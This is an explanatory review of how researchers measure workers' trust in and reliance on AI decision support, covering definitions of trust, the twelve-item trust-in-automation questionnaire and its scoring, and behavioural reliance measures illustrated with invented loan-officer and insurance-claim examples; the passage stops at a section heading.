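# Measuring trust in and reliance on AI decision support at work: direct questions, indirect questions and their costs

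## What trust and reliance mean, and why they are hard to measure

AI decision support is software that gives a score, prediction or recommendation to a person who makes or signs off a decision. Hospitals use it to flag patients who may be in danger, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and advertising companies to predict how well a design will perform. The person can in principle disregard the output, so the system's effect depends partly on how people respond to it. Researchers in psychology, engineering and human-computer interaction have therefore studied whether people trust these systems and how far they rely on them. In research, trust usually means an attitude and reliance a behaviour, though the words are close to synonyms in everyday speech. A method that suits one may therefore tell us little about the other.

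Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* (2023) describes a nurse who was required to rely on an alert she did not trust. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm was not taking the patient's leukaemia into account. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any patient the system flagged, and she needed a physician's approval to override it. In 2026 she told Scientific American that she had often followed alarms from another monitoring device, the BioButton, to no purpose.

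Suppose a researcher is studying the ward when a nurse in this position starts the protocol. The hospital's log will show that she followed the alert, and a questionnaire that afternoon will show that she has a low opinion of it. If the patient turns out not to have sepsis, the usual scoring rule will class her as over-reliant because she acted on wrong advice, even though she recognised the error before she acted. All three records are correct, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge her. The researcher should decide what to record based on which property the study is meant to measure.

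### An attitude and a behaviour

The definition of trust that experimenters cite most often comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. By this definition, a person can trust a system only if she depends on it for something she wants, does not know for certain that its advice is right, and has something to lose. For example, a patient who accepts a risky treatment for a serious illness because she expects it to work trusts her doctor. If the illness is mild and the treatment harmless, accepting it shows only confidence, which is weaker than trust.

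The parts of the definition are harder to separate in the nurse's case than the wording suggests. Her goal is the patient's recovery, and it is uncertain whether he has sepsis. But she faces risks from both the system's mistakes and an employer who expects her to follow the protocol. Only the first risk has much to do with trust in the system, and her answer to a loosely worded question about "risk" could reflect either.

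Reliance means letting the system's output shape what one decides or does. Lee and See distinguished it from trust using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so many factors can affect whether one leads to the other, such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system. Lee and See therefore concluded, in an often-quoted phrase, that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

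Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See's example of trust without reliance is an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reliance without trust. A student interviewed about AI help with coursework thought the AI was terrible at mathematics but used it anyway, because no other help was available at two in the morning. The study interviewed only eight students, who described their own habits, so it shows that reliance without trust occurs but not how common it is. At work, reliance without trust can also result from mandated use, where the employer requires workers to use a system whatever they think of it. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025),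 for example, studied advertising designers whose employer had made an AI score part of their job.

### When reliance is appropriate

Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who undermined the potential benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them. Researchers would now call the crew's mistake over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and the operators' mistake under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

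Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person can score well on this definition without exercising any judgment. For example, a clerk who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 95 times in 100 follows 95 correct recommendations and five wrong ones without assessing any of them. Some researchers therefore reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis found three competing ways of counting appropriate reliance across 22 experiments, so two studies that report it may have measured different things.

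Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, or how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A person can trust one function of a system and distrust another, and a single rating of "the system" averages over the difference. Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, since a nurse may rightly distrust an alert and still have to act on it. *Beyond AI Literacy*, a 2026 review of measures for competent use of generative AI, warns against treating a high or low trust rating as a sign of how well someone judges. It argues that appropriate reliance depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether the person's action fits the risk of the task.

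### A contested word

Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman's 1995 definition, about as influential as Lee and See's, makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, illustrate the difference with a driver who says she trusts her navigation system and then stays on her usual route. She may well trust it by Lee and See's definition, but she does not by the 1995 definition, at least on this trip. To reconcile the two, Wisniewski and colleagues propose that people weigh how trustworthy the system seems against their prospects without it, and that trust is the willingness that results. If that is right, the question "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures perceived trustworthiness, which is only one ingredient of trust.

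Other studies use "trust" to mean behaviour. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments on whether explaining an AI system's output makes people trust it more. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and "trust" was the percentage of cases in which they followed the machine's prediction. Explanations raised that percentage. In the other, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, participants studied an algorithm for university admissions and rated their trust on a survey scale. Explanations made no difference to the ratings. These results could both be true, despite appearing contradictory, because people may follow a machine more often without having a higher opinion of it. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will use a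 system, while those who measure only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it.

Philosophers have drawn the line between trust and reliance differently. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another's good will. She observed that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock; if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier also wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, for example, people may have no choice but to keep buying there, with suspicion and anxiety. This is close to the situation of workers who are required to use an AI system.

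The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports two objections to Baier's account: we seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Some theorists do not separate trust from reliance, and hold that to trust people is just to judge the risk of relying on them to be low. But if Baier is roughly right, nobody can trust a score in the full sense, just as nobody can trust an alarm clock. The question "Do you trust the system?" is then either a figure of speech or a question about the developers and managers behind it. A professional who replies "no, it's only a tool" may be making Baier's point and have no complaint about the system's accuracy.

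Trust is a contested construct, meaning that researchers, or the people they study, disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that it is easy to mistake a dispute about what such a construct means for a dispute about how to measure it. They write about fairness, but their argument also applies to the two experiments on explanations. Improving the survey scale or the percentage would not make the experiments agree, because they measured different things. Jacobs and Wallach recommend that researchers state which understanding of a construct they are measuring.

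### What the experiments leave out

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers, published between 2005 and the beginning of 2021, that reported experiments on human trust in AI where a human made the final decision. Only 22 of the papers, about a quarter, defined trust, and they used eleven different definitions. Three of the eleven mentioned vulnerability, including Lee and See's, which ten papers adopted. When a study doesn't define trust, readers can't tell whether it measured the right thing.

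The missing vulnerability is arguably worse, because it affects what participants experienced and can't be fixed by later clarification. In twelve studies participants had nothing at stake. Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies attached real consequences to the decisions, such as a bonus or a tedious wait after each error. Far more used imaginary ones, such as game points, a simulated car accident or virtual casualties. It is doubtful that an imaginary accident makes anyone feel vulnerable, and participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. If vulnerability is part of trust, some of this research measured confidence instead. Participants also often differed from people at work, since in 59 per cent of the studies they had no experience of either the system or the task.

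The vocabulary is so unsettled that Vereschak and colleagues use it inconsistently themselves. They first define reliance as following a recommendation and compliance as asking for one, then later swap the two definitions. Their corpus came from a single digital library and stops in early 2021, so it cannot show whether practice has since improved.

### How to tell whether a measure works

Researchers cannot observe trust, so once they have defined it, they must infer it from answers or behaviour. The rule they use to do this, such as averaging twelve ratings or counting accepted recommendations, is the operationalisation. Construct validity is how far the resulting number captures the construct, here trust as they defined it, and not something else. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree, and they describe several ways of testing it, three of which are especially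 useful for trust.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach cite an American schoolteacher, Sarah Wysocki, who received a low score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. Such disagreement is evidence against the model. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two measures with the same flaw will agree with each other. For example, if workers adjust their answers to please management, a form of social desirability bias, two trust questionnaires will give similar results that are both wrong.

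The measure should also be distinct from measures of other things (discriminant validity). *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a tool for measuring depression, which should not turn out to measure anxiety. Some correlation between the two is expected, and there is no agreed threshold for how much is too much. Trust in AI could easily be confused with a general liking for technology. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports correlations for a new trust scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Trust correlated at .44 with how often people used generative AI, at .57 with acceptance of technology in general, and at .59 with AI literacy. The paper presents these figures as support for the scale, but they could equally mean that the score partly measures how comfortable people are with computers.

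Finally, a measure should have predictive validity, meaning that it predicts what the construct is expected to lead to. For trust, the natural outcome to predict is reliance. If trust guides reliance without determining it, a questionnaire that fails to predict behaviour may be a bad one, or it may be a good one used in a workplace where other factors determine what people do. Where every nurse must follow every alert, for example, those who trust the system and those who do not will behave alike, so there is no variation in reliance to predict. Repeating the questionnaire some weeks later will not show whether it is a good one, because a changed score could mean that the measure is unstable or that the nurse's trust has changed.

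### Three meanings of "indirect"

A direct question names the construct, as in "Do you trust the system?" Researchers who doubt the answers often turn to what they call indirect methods, a term that covers three quite different procedures.

Researchers sometimes infer trust from people's decisions, such as how often they accept a recommendation, without asking about trust at all. Vereschak and colleagues propose calling such figures "trust-related behavioral measures", to remind readers that the behaviour is not the attitude. A log of accepted alerts is good evidence that people relied on the system, but poor evidence of why they did.

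In survey research, "indirect" more often refers to question formats that conceal each respondent's view, even if the survey mentions trust openly. For example, a survey may ask respondents how many statements in a list are true of them, but not which ones. With enough answers, a researcher can estimate what share of a group distrusts the system without learning who does.

In an indirect interview, the interviewer infers trust or distrust from answers to other questions, such as how a designer uses a score or what she does when it contradicts her. This lets people bring up things that no scale would have listed, but it leaves much of the interpretation to the researcher. A nurse who is asked what happens when she disagrees with an alert may mention the protocol, the physician's approval and her opinion of the algorithm in one sentence, and the researcher has to decide which of these is evidence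 about trust.

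## Asking directly with trust questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. This fits Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, since the person who holds an attitude is the obvious one to ask about it. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), the most cited questionnaire is a list of twelve statements. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) proposed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, and a journal version followed in 2000.

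Respondents rate how well each of the twelve statements fits their impression of the system, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Only one statement, "I can trust the system", mentions trust directly. Others express closely related ideas, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system". Averaging several statements is better than using one because a respondent may misread any single statement, and such errors tend to cancel out. But this works only if all the statements measure the same thing, and researchers disagree about whether these twelve do.

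### Where the twelve statements came from

Earlier questionnaires reflected their authors' theories of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word. They collected 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to describe trust and distrust and to say which words were related to trust. This left 96 words, including some new ones from the students' descriptions. Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of the 30 words most closely related to trust or distrust, including pairs such as "love" and "sneaky".

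Jian and colleagues then used cluster analysis to group the 30 words by how similar people judged them to be, and wrote twelve statements to match the groups. "Cruel" and "harm" became a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" all became "The system is reliable", which conveys little of the meaning of "friendship" or "love".

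The scale rests on less evidence than its popularity suggests. Only ten of the 30 people in the last stage compared the words with automated systems in mind; the others were thinking of trust between people or trust in general. Nobody rated an actual system at any stage. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and explained that it could be validated by making an automated system perform worse and checking whether people's ratings and use of it fall together. In 2025, reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, gave the journal version six out of 13 marks. They found no definition of trust, no test of reliability or validity, and no account of how the words became statements.

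Without a definition of trust, it is hard to say which statements belong in a trust questionnaire. Some of the seven students thought "familiarity" had nothing to do with trust, but Jian and colleagues kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. The 120 raters then placed it among the five words closest to trust in automated systems, and it became the statement "I am familiar with the system". In Scharowski and colleagues' data, this statement has by far the weakest link to the other six favourable ones. This is unsurprising, since a nurse can be familiar with an alert and still consider it useless.

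### From answers to a score

Seven of the statements are favourable to the system and five are unfavourable. To combine them into one trust score, researchers subtract each unfavourable answer from 8, so that a 7 for "I am wary of the system" counts as 1, and then average all twelve numbers. Jian and colleagues' report gives no scoring rule, but it treats trust and distrust as opposites, which makes a single score the natural choice. Other researchers leave the unfavourable answers as they are and report two averages, one for trust and one for distrust.

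The choice can change the result completely. In an invented example, a loan officer has worked with an AI credit score for two years. She has found it accurate for applicants with a salary but suspects that it treats the self-employed unfairly, so she is both confident in it and wary of it. A colleague who joined last week has seen the score only a few times and has no strong opinion. The table gives their answers, with the statements shortened.

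| Statement | Loan officer's answer | Counts as | New colleague's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Underhanded | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| I am suspicious of it | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| I am wary of it | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Harmful outcome | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| I am confident in it | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Provides security | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Has integrity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dependable | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
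| Reliable | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| I can trust it | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| I am familiar with it | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| **Single score (all twelve)** | | **4.17** | | **4.17** |
| **Distrust score (first five)** | **5.0** | | **2.2** | |
| **Trust score (last seven)** | **5.0** | | **3.0** | |

The officer and the newcomer get the same single score, and both look close to neutral. The separate scores show that the officer feels both strong trust and strong distrust, while the newcomer feels little of either. This difference matters to a bank because the newcomer needs experience of the system, while the officer may have found a fault in it. Scharowski and colleagues make the same point with a chatbot that writes good poems but invents scientific references, since someone who knows it well has grounds for both trust and distrust.

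Separate trust and distrust scores can make carelessness look like mixed feelings. Suppose a third employee is in a hurry and marks 5 on every line. His trust and distrust scores are both 5.0, the same as the loan officer's, although he has told the bank nothing. Psychologists call the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts forward acquiescence bias. A standard protection is to mix favourable and unfavourable statements, so that careless agreement cancels out when the unfavourable answers are reversed and combined with the rest. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), for example, describes rewording three statements in a different trust scale, so that "very predictable" became "very unpredictable". The hurried employee's single score is 4.17, close to the neutral point, which is about right for someone who has expressed no opinion. However,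 a single score also hides the mixed feelings of someone like the loan officer.

### One attitude or two

Jian and colleagues did have evidence that trust and distrust are opposites. Across the 96 words, average ratings of closeness to trust and closeness to distrust correlated at about −.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. But this correlation only describes how the words' meanings relate. People would probably also rate "tenderness" as close to love and far from hate, yet someone can love and hate the same person. To find out whether trust and distrust can coexist, researchers need many people to rate actual systems.

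Scharowski and colleagues did this with 1,485 American participants recruited online. Each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. In one video the AI worked properly and in the other it failed. The good chatbot correctly answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video the participants filled in the twelve statements, with "the AI" in place of "the system".

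The researchers tested the structure of the scale with confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst assumes that a certain number of underlying properties, called factors, produce the answers, calculates the correlations between statements that would result, and compares them with the actual ones. A single factor did badly on all three main measures of fit. With separate factors for trust and distrust, the comparative fit index rose from .887 to .952, just above the usual threshold of .95, and the average error in the predicted correlations fell from .085 to .051, where anything up to .08 is acceptable. The third measure, the root mean square error of approximation, improved from .157 to .103 but should have been below .06. Two factors therefore describe the answers clearly better than one, but not especially well. Scharowski and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to report two scores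 and never to combine them.

The two scores correlated at −.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the −.95 in the original report, but the comparison is unsound because the −.70 is a correlation across people and the −.95 is a correlation across words. The −.70 also pools people who had seen a working AI with people who had seen a failing one. A failure lowers trust and raises distrust, so pooling the groups makes the two seem more opposed. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the correlation was only about −.5 among people who had watched the same video. People who trust a system equally can therefore differ a good deal in how much they distrust it.

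Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may have produced two factors because of how the statements are worded, as has happened with questionnaires about usability and website design. All five distrust statements are unfavourable and all seven trust statements are favourable. They reply that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two are associated with different emotions. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, the two correlations for each type of feeling should differ only in sign.

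This evidence is weaker than it appears, because acquiescence, the tendency to give high ratings to everything, would produce the same pattern. People who do this report more trust, more distrust and more of every emotion, which strengthens the positive correlations and weakens the negative ones. The videos also showed only success or failure, the situations where trust and distrust are most likely to look like opposites. A better test would use a system that is good at one task and bad at another. If trust and distrust are separate, people who know such a system should score high on both.

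In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) reached a different recommendation from similar results. In their first two studies, 540 Americans read short descriptions of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a medical app, that performed well or badly, or behaved with or without integrity. An exploratory factor analysis, which does not assume the number of factors in advance, found two. In the second study, they tested two versions of this structure and found at least adequate fit for both, but did not report testing a single factor for comparison. They still scored the scale as a single average because they took its high internal consistency to mean that the statements measured a similar construct.

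Internal consistency cannot support that conclusion. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, was .94 in both studies. For standardised answers it depends only on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A high alpha shows that the total score is fairly free of random error, but not that it measures one thing. With twelve statements, an average correlation of .57 gives an alpha of .94. Suppose the five distrust statements correlate at .75 with one another, as do the seven trust statements, but the correlation across the two groups is only .41 after the distrust statements are reverse-scored. The average is still .57 and alpha is still .94, although the statements clearly form two groups.

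The statement "I am wary of the system" did not fit neatly in either group. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, it was linked to both factors, slightly more strongly to trust than to distrust. The second study favoured placing it with distrust, as Scharowski and colleagues do. Still, the ambiguity makes sense at work, where an experienced professional may be wary of any source of advice, even a good one, because checking is part of the job. If so, reverse-scoring her answer counts her diligence as a lack of trust.

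### A three-item version

Twelve statements take long enough to interrupt people's work, so researchers usually present them once, at the end of a task. McGrath and colleagues wanted a version short enough to repeat. They kept the three statements whose ratings agreed best with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the system. These were about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further studies with 362 people in total, this version distinguished good systems from bad ones, as the full scale did.

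All three statements are favourable. The loan officer's answers to them average 5.3 and the newcomer's 3.0, so the short version separates two people whom the full scale scored alike. But it also makes the officer look like a satisfied user, because it doesn't measure her suspicion. It has no protection against careless agreement either, so the hurried employee would score 5.0, nearly as high as the officer. Alpha for the short version was .97, which by the same formula implies that the three statements correlate at about .9, so respondents are answering nearly the same question three times. This is a sensible way to reduce error in a quick measure, but it brings back most of the limits of a single question.

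McGrath and colleagues also tested whether trust scores predict people's intention to rely on a system. Participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", and in the first two studies trust, together with age, gender and a few other variables, accounted for over 70 per cent of the variation in these ratings. This is a strong result, but participants answered the trust and intention questions in one sitting, about a system they had only read about. As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, people may not act on their stated intentions, so the result doesn't show whether trust scores predict behaviour.

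They had expected people who generally trust others to score higher, but mostly found no such relation. Scores were more consistently related to a general readiness to trust machines. This also counts in the scale's favour, because the scale does not seem to be measuring a trusting personality. If it were, that would be a serious failure of discriminant validity.

### A bias towards favourable answers

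Even a scale that measures the right thing may overstate trust. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested whether the twelve statements themselves bias people's answers, and found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so the bias could affect a large body of research.

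How much this bias matters depends on how researchers use the scores. If it raises all scores by about the same amount, an experiment that compares two versions of a system will still show which one people trust more. The bias is more serious when researchers need to know the level of trust. A hospital that finds an average of 4.6 among its nurses may conclude that they lean towards trusting the alert, when bias in the form has added half a point. Research on calibration has the same problem because it compares people's level of trust with the level that the system's performance justifies.

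*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making* (2020), a study of a decision aid for weather hazards in aviation, reports no unusual skew in its trust scores. This does not refute Gutzwiller and colleagues, because statistical skew describes whether one tail of a distribution is longer than the other, and scores can be symmetrical and still all be half a point too high. Scharowski and colleagues' averages are somewhat more reassuring. The failing chatbot and the failing vehicle scored only about 2 for trust, and even the chatbot that got everything right scored no more than 4.57. Respondents are evidently willing to give low ratings when a system has plainly failed, though there could still be a smaller upward bias.

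### Changing the words

Researchers often adapt a questionnaire to the system they are studying. Scharowski and colleagues report an estimate by Vereschak and colleagues that more than half of publications make such changes. Some changes are small, as when *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) replaces "the system" with "the automated decision aid". Others produce statements that are hard to rate. In *Motivation to interaction media* (2023), a study of displays in autonomous vehicles, participants rated whether "the interaction mode/virtual image" was deceptive and behaved in an underhanded manner. The paper describes the original scale as validated, but validation of statements about a system does not automatically apply to statements about an image.

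There can be good reasons to change the wording. In *Humans vs. Robots* (2026), participants watched a human or robotic hand point at things. In pilot tests, some took "the system" to mean the stage on which the hand appeared, so the researchers changed the word to "arm", although they knew that earlier work advised against such changes. With the original wording, some participants would have rated their trust in the stage instead of the hand. But the study also presents, as an example from the scale, a statement about relying on the system "to act consistently", which is not among Jian and colleagues' twelve. Two studies that cite the same scale may therefore have asked their participants different questions.

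The remedy is to test the scale again after changing it, but according to Scharowski and colleagues researchers rarely do. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022) are an exception. For *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and Automation Scale*, they translated the statements and then examined how the new version performed among Chinese adults. The problem is common enough to have its own review, *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025), which warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated survey by altering its parts. A full validation with hundreds of participants is impractical for most workplace studies, but researchers can ask a few employees what they think each statement refers to. Doing so could have revealed the confusion about the stage in *Humans vs. Robots*, even without a pilot experiment.

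### The case for asking directly

Direct scales remain popular partly because they are cheap and quick to run. Scharowski and colleagues paid 1,500 people £1.50 each, about £2,250 in all, and had 2,970 complete sets of answers after removing careless respondents. Sessions averaged eleven minutes, including both videos and several other questionnaires. An employer could send the twelve statements to a whole department without observing anyone's work or connecting to any software.

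Trust questionnaires also respond to changes in the system. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not, while distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. That contrast is extreme. An employer is more likely to be choosing between a fairly good tool and a slightly better one, which is closer to what the aviation study tested. Its average trust score was 4.02 with the least accurate support, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. Scores barely changed between moderate and high support, either because the scale is too coarse or because participants did not notice the difference.

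Researchers can track trust over time by repeating a scale, which would be laborious with interviews. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants rated their trust after every trial and completed two longer questionnaires at the end. In a workplace, repeated ratings could show whether employees lose trust after an obvious error and how long they take to regain it. However, answering so often may change how people treat the system.

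A shared scale should also let researchers compare results from different studies, which a question invented for one project rarely allows, but only if they use the same statements and score them the same way. They also can't treat different scales as interchangeable. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared Jian and colleagues' scale with a newer one and concluded that the two measure different things, even though both are called trust.

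When people behave alike because they are required to use the system, a questionnaire can still distinguish those who find it dependable from those who do not, as long as both groups feel free to answer honestly.

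## Working out reliance from decisions

Reliance is a behaviour, so researchers can measure it without depending on people to say honestly what they think of a system. They record the advice, the person's decision and, if known, the right answer. But the advice may not have influenced a decision that matches it. A doctor who can see a fracture on an X-ray will report it whether or not the software has marked it. Researchers have devised many measures to separate such coincidences from reliance, and the same decisions can look careful or careless depending on the measure.

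### Deciding before or after the advice

In a one-step protocol, people see the case and the advice together and make a single decision. In a two-step protocol, they first decide alone, then see the advice and make a final decision. The two-step protocol comes from research on how people take advice from one another. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue for it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because, without a first decision, nobody can tell whether a person recognised good advice or already had the same answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used two or more steps, while four used one step, in some cases alongside the other protocol.

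However, asking for a first decision can change the final one. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the protocols with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (the one-step group), and the other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis (the two-step group). When the AI flagged a finding, the one-step group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the two-step group 65 per cent. The two-step group agreed less with the AI whether or not it was right, and rated it less useful.

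The size of the gap is uncertain with so few radiologists, but its direction makes sense. People tend to give extra weight to whatever they consider first, an effect called anchoring, and someone who has already committed to a diagnosis has a reason to defend it. A two-step experiment may therefore underestimate how much people rely on a system in workplaces where the advice comes first.

In the 2025 study *Interacting with fallible AI*, 131 people classified 216 images alone and, on a different day, classified images of the same kind with advice that supposedly came from an AI. By then they no longer had a fresh answer to defend. But people are not perfectly consistent, so some answers would change even without advice. Someone who guessed both times would change about half of their answers. A control group that did the task twice without advice would show how many changes to expect.

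### Twenty insurance claims

Suppose an insurance assessor judges whether each of 20 old claims was fraudulent, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's verdict. The insurer already knows the correct answers. The table shows her results, which are invented for this example.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Her final answer | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 |
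| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |

Each claim had only two possible answers, so when the assessor and the AI were both wrong, they had given the same answer. They therefore agreed from the start on 12 claims, the nine that both got right and the three that both got wrong, and disagreed on the other eight. The assessor never changed an answer that matched the AI's.

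The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. Hers is 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, but 12 of those agreements needed no influence from the AI, because she had given the same answer before seeing its verdict. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. She switched on five claims out of eight, or 63 per cent. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both rates, but uses only the initial disagreements to judge whether reliance was appropriate, since the other cases do not clearly show reliance.

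Neither rate distinguishes good advice from bad. To measure over-reliance, a researcher can count how often the person ended up with the AI's answer when it was wrong. The assessor did so on five claims out of six, or 83 per cent. To measure under-reliance, the researcher counts how often she rejected correct advice, which was on two claims out of 14, or 14 per cent. These figures make her look easier to mislead than she was, because on three of the five claims where she accepted wrong advice, she had made the same mistake on her own. The AI misled her on only two. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference is ethically important, and it would also interest an insurer that wanted to know whether the AI was causing errors or failing to prevent them.

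The veterinary radiologists' results are a more extreme example, from real data. In the two-step group, final diagnoses matched the AI on 89 per cent of findings, but the radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing its output. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, and the AI marked only 11 per cent of findings as present, so a radiologist who left every answer on the default "no" would also have agreed with it 89 per cent of the time.

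### Relative reliance

Schemmer and colleagues' own measures leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed at first. The remaining cases go into two fractions:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

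Both measures run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. The assessor's relative AI reliance is 3/5, because she took correct advice on three of the five claims where she needed it. Her relative self-reliance is 1/3, because she kept only one of the three right answers that the AI disputed. She rejected correct advice on the other two of the five claims, which gives an under-reliance rate of 40 per cent. The earlier figure was 14 per cent because it divided the same two claims by 14, so a reported rate of under-reliance is hard to interpret without its denominator.

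Her final accuracy follows directly from the two fractions. She got the nine claims that both had right, three-fifths of the five that only the AI had right, and a third of the three that only she had right:

9 + (5 × 3/5) + (3 × 1/3) = 13

She would have scored 12 alone, and the AI would have scored 14. The advice helped her slightly, but the insurer would have done better using the AI's answers alone. Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding test, under which people rely appropriately only if they and the AI together do better than either would alone.

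In one experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. This explanation raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 per cent, a borderline significant difference, while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 72 to 69 per cent. Final accuracy was 54 per cent without explanations and 56 per cent with them, neither significantly different from people's accuracy without advice.

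Researchers need to report both fractions, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features the AI had used, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Together, these results suggest that examples made people more inclined to accept advice, whether good or bad. A researcher who reported only the first result might have recommended examples as a way to help people use good advice.

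Excluding cases where the person initially agreed with the AI leaves few to measure. The assessor's relative self-reliance rests on three claims, and one different decision would have doubled it or reduced it to zero. Each person's initial answers also determine which claims she is measured on. An expert who errs only on the hardest claims is judged on how she takes advice about those, while a beginner's relative AI reliance includes easy claims where the AI's verdict is obviously right once pointed out. The expert may therefore score lower without being more stubborn.

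### Telling good advice from bad

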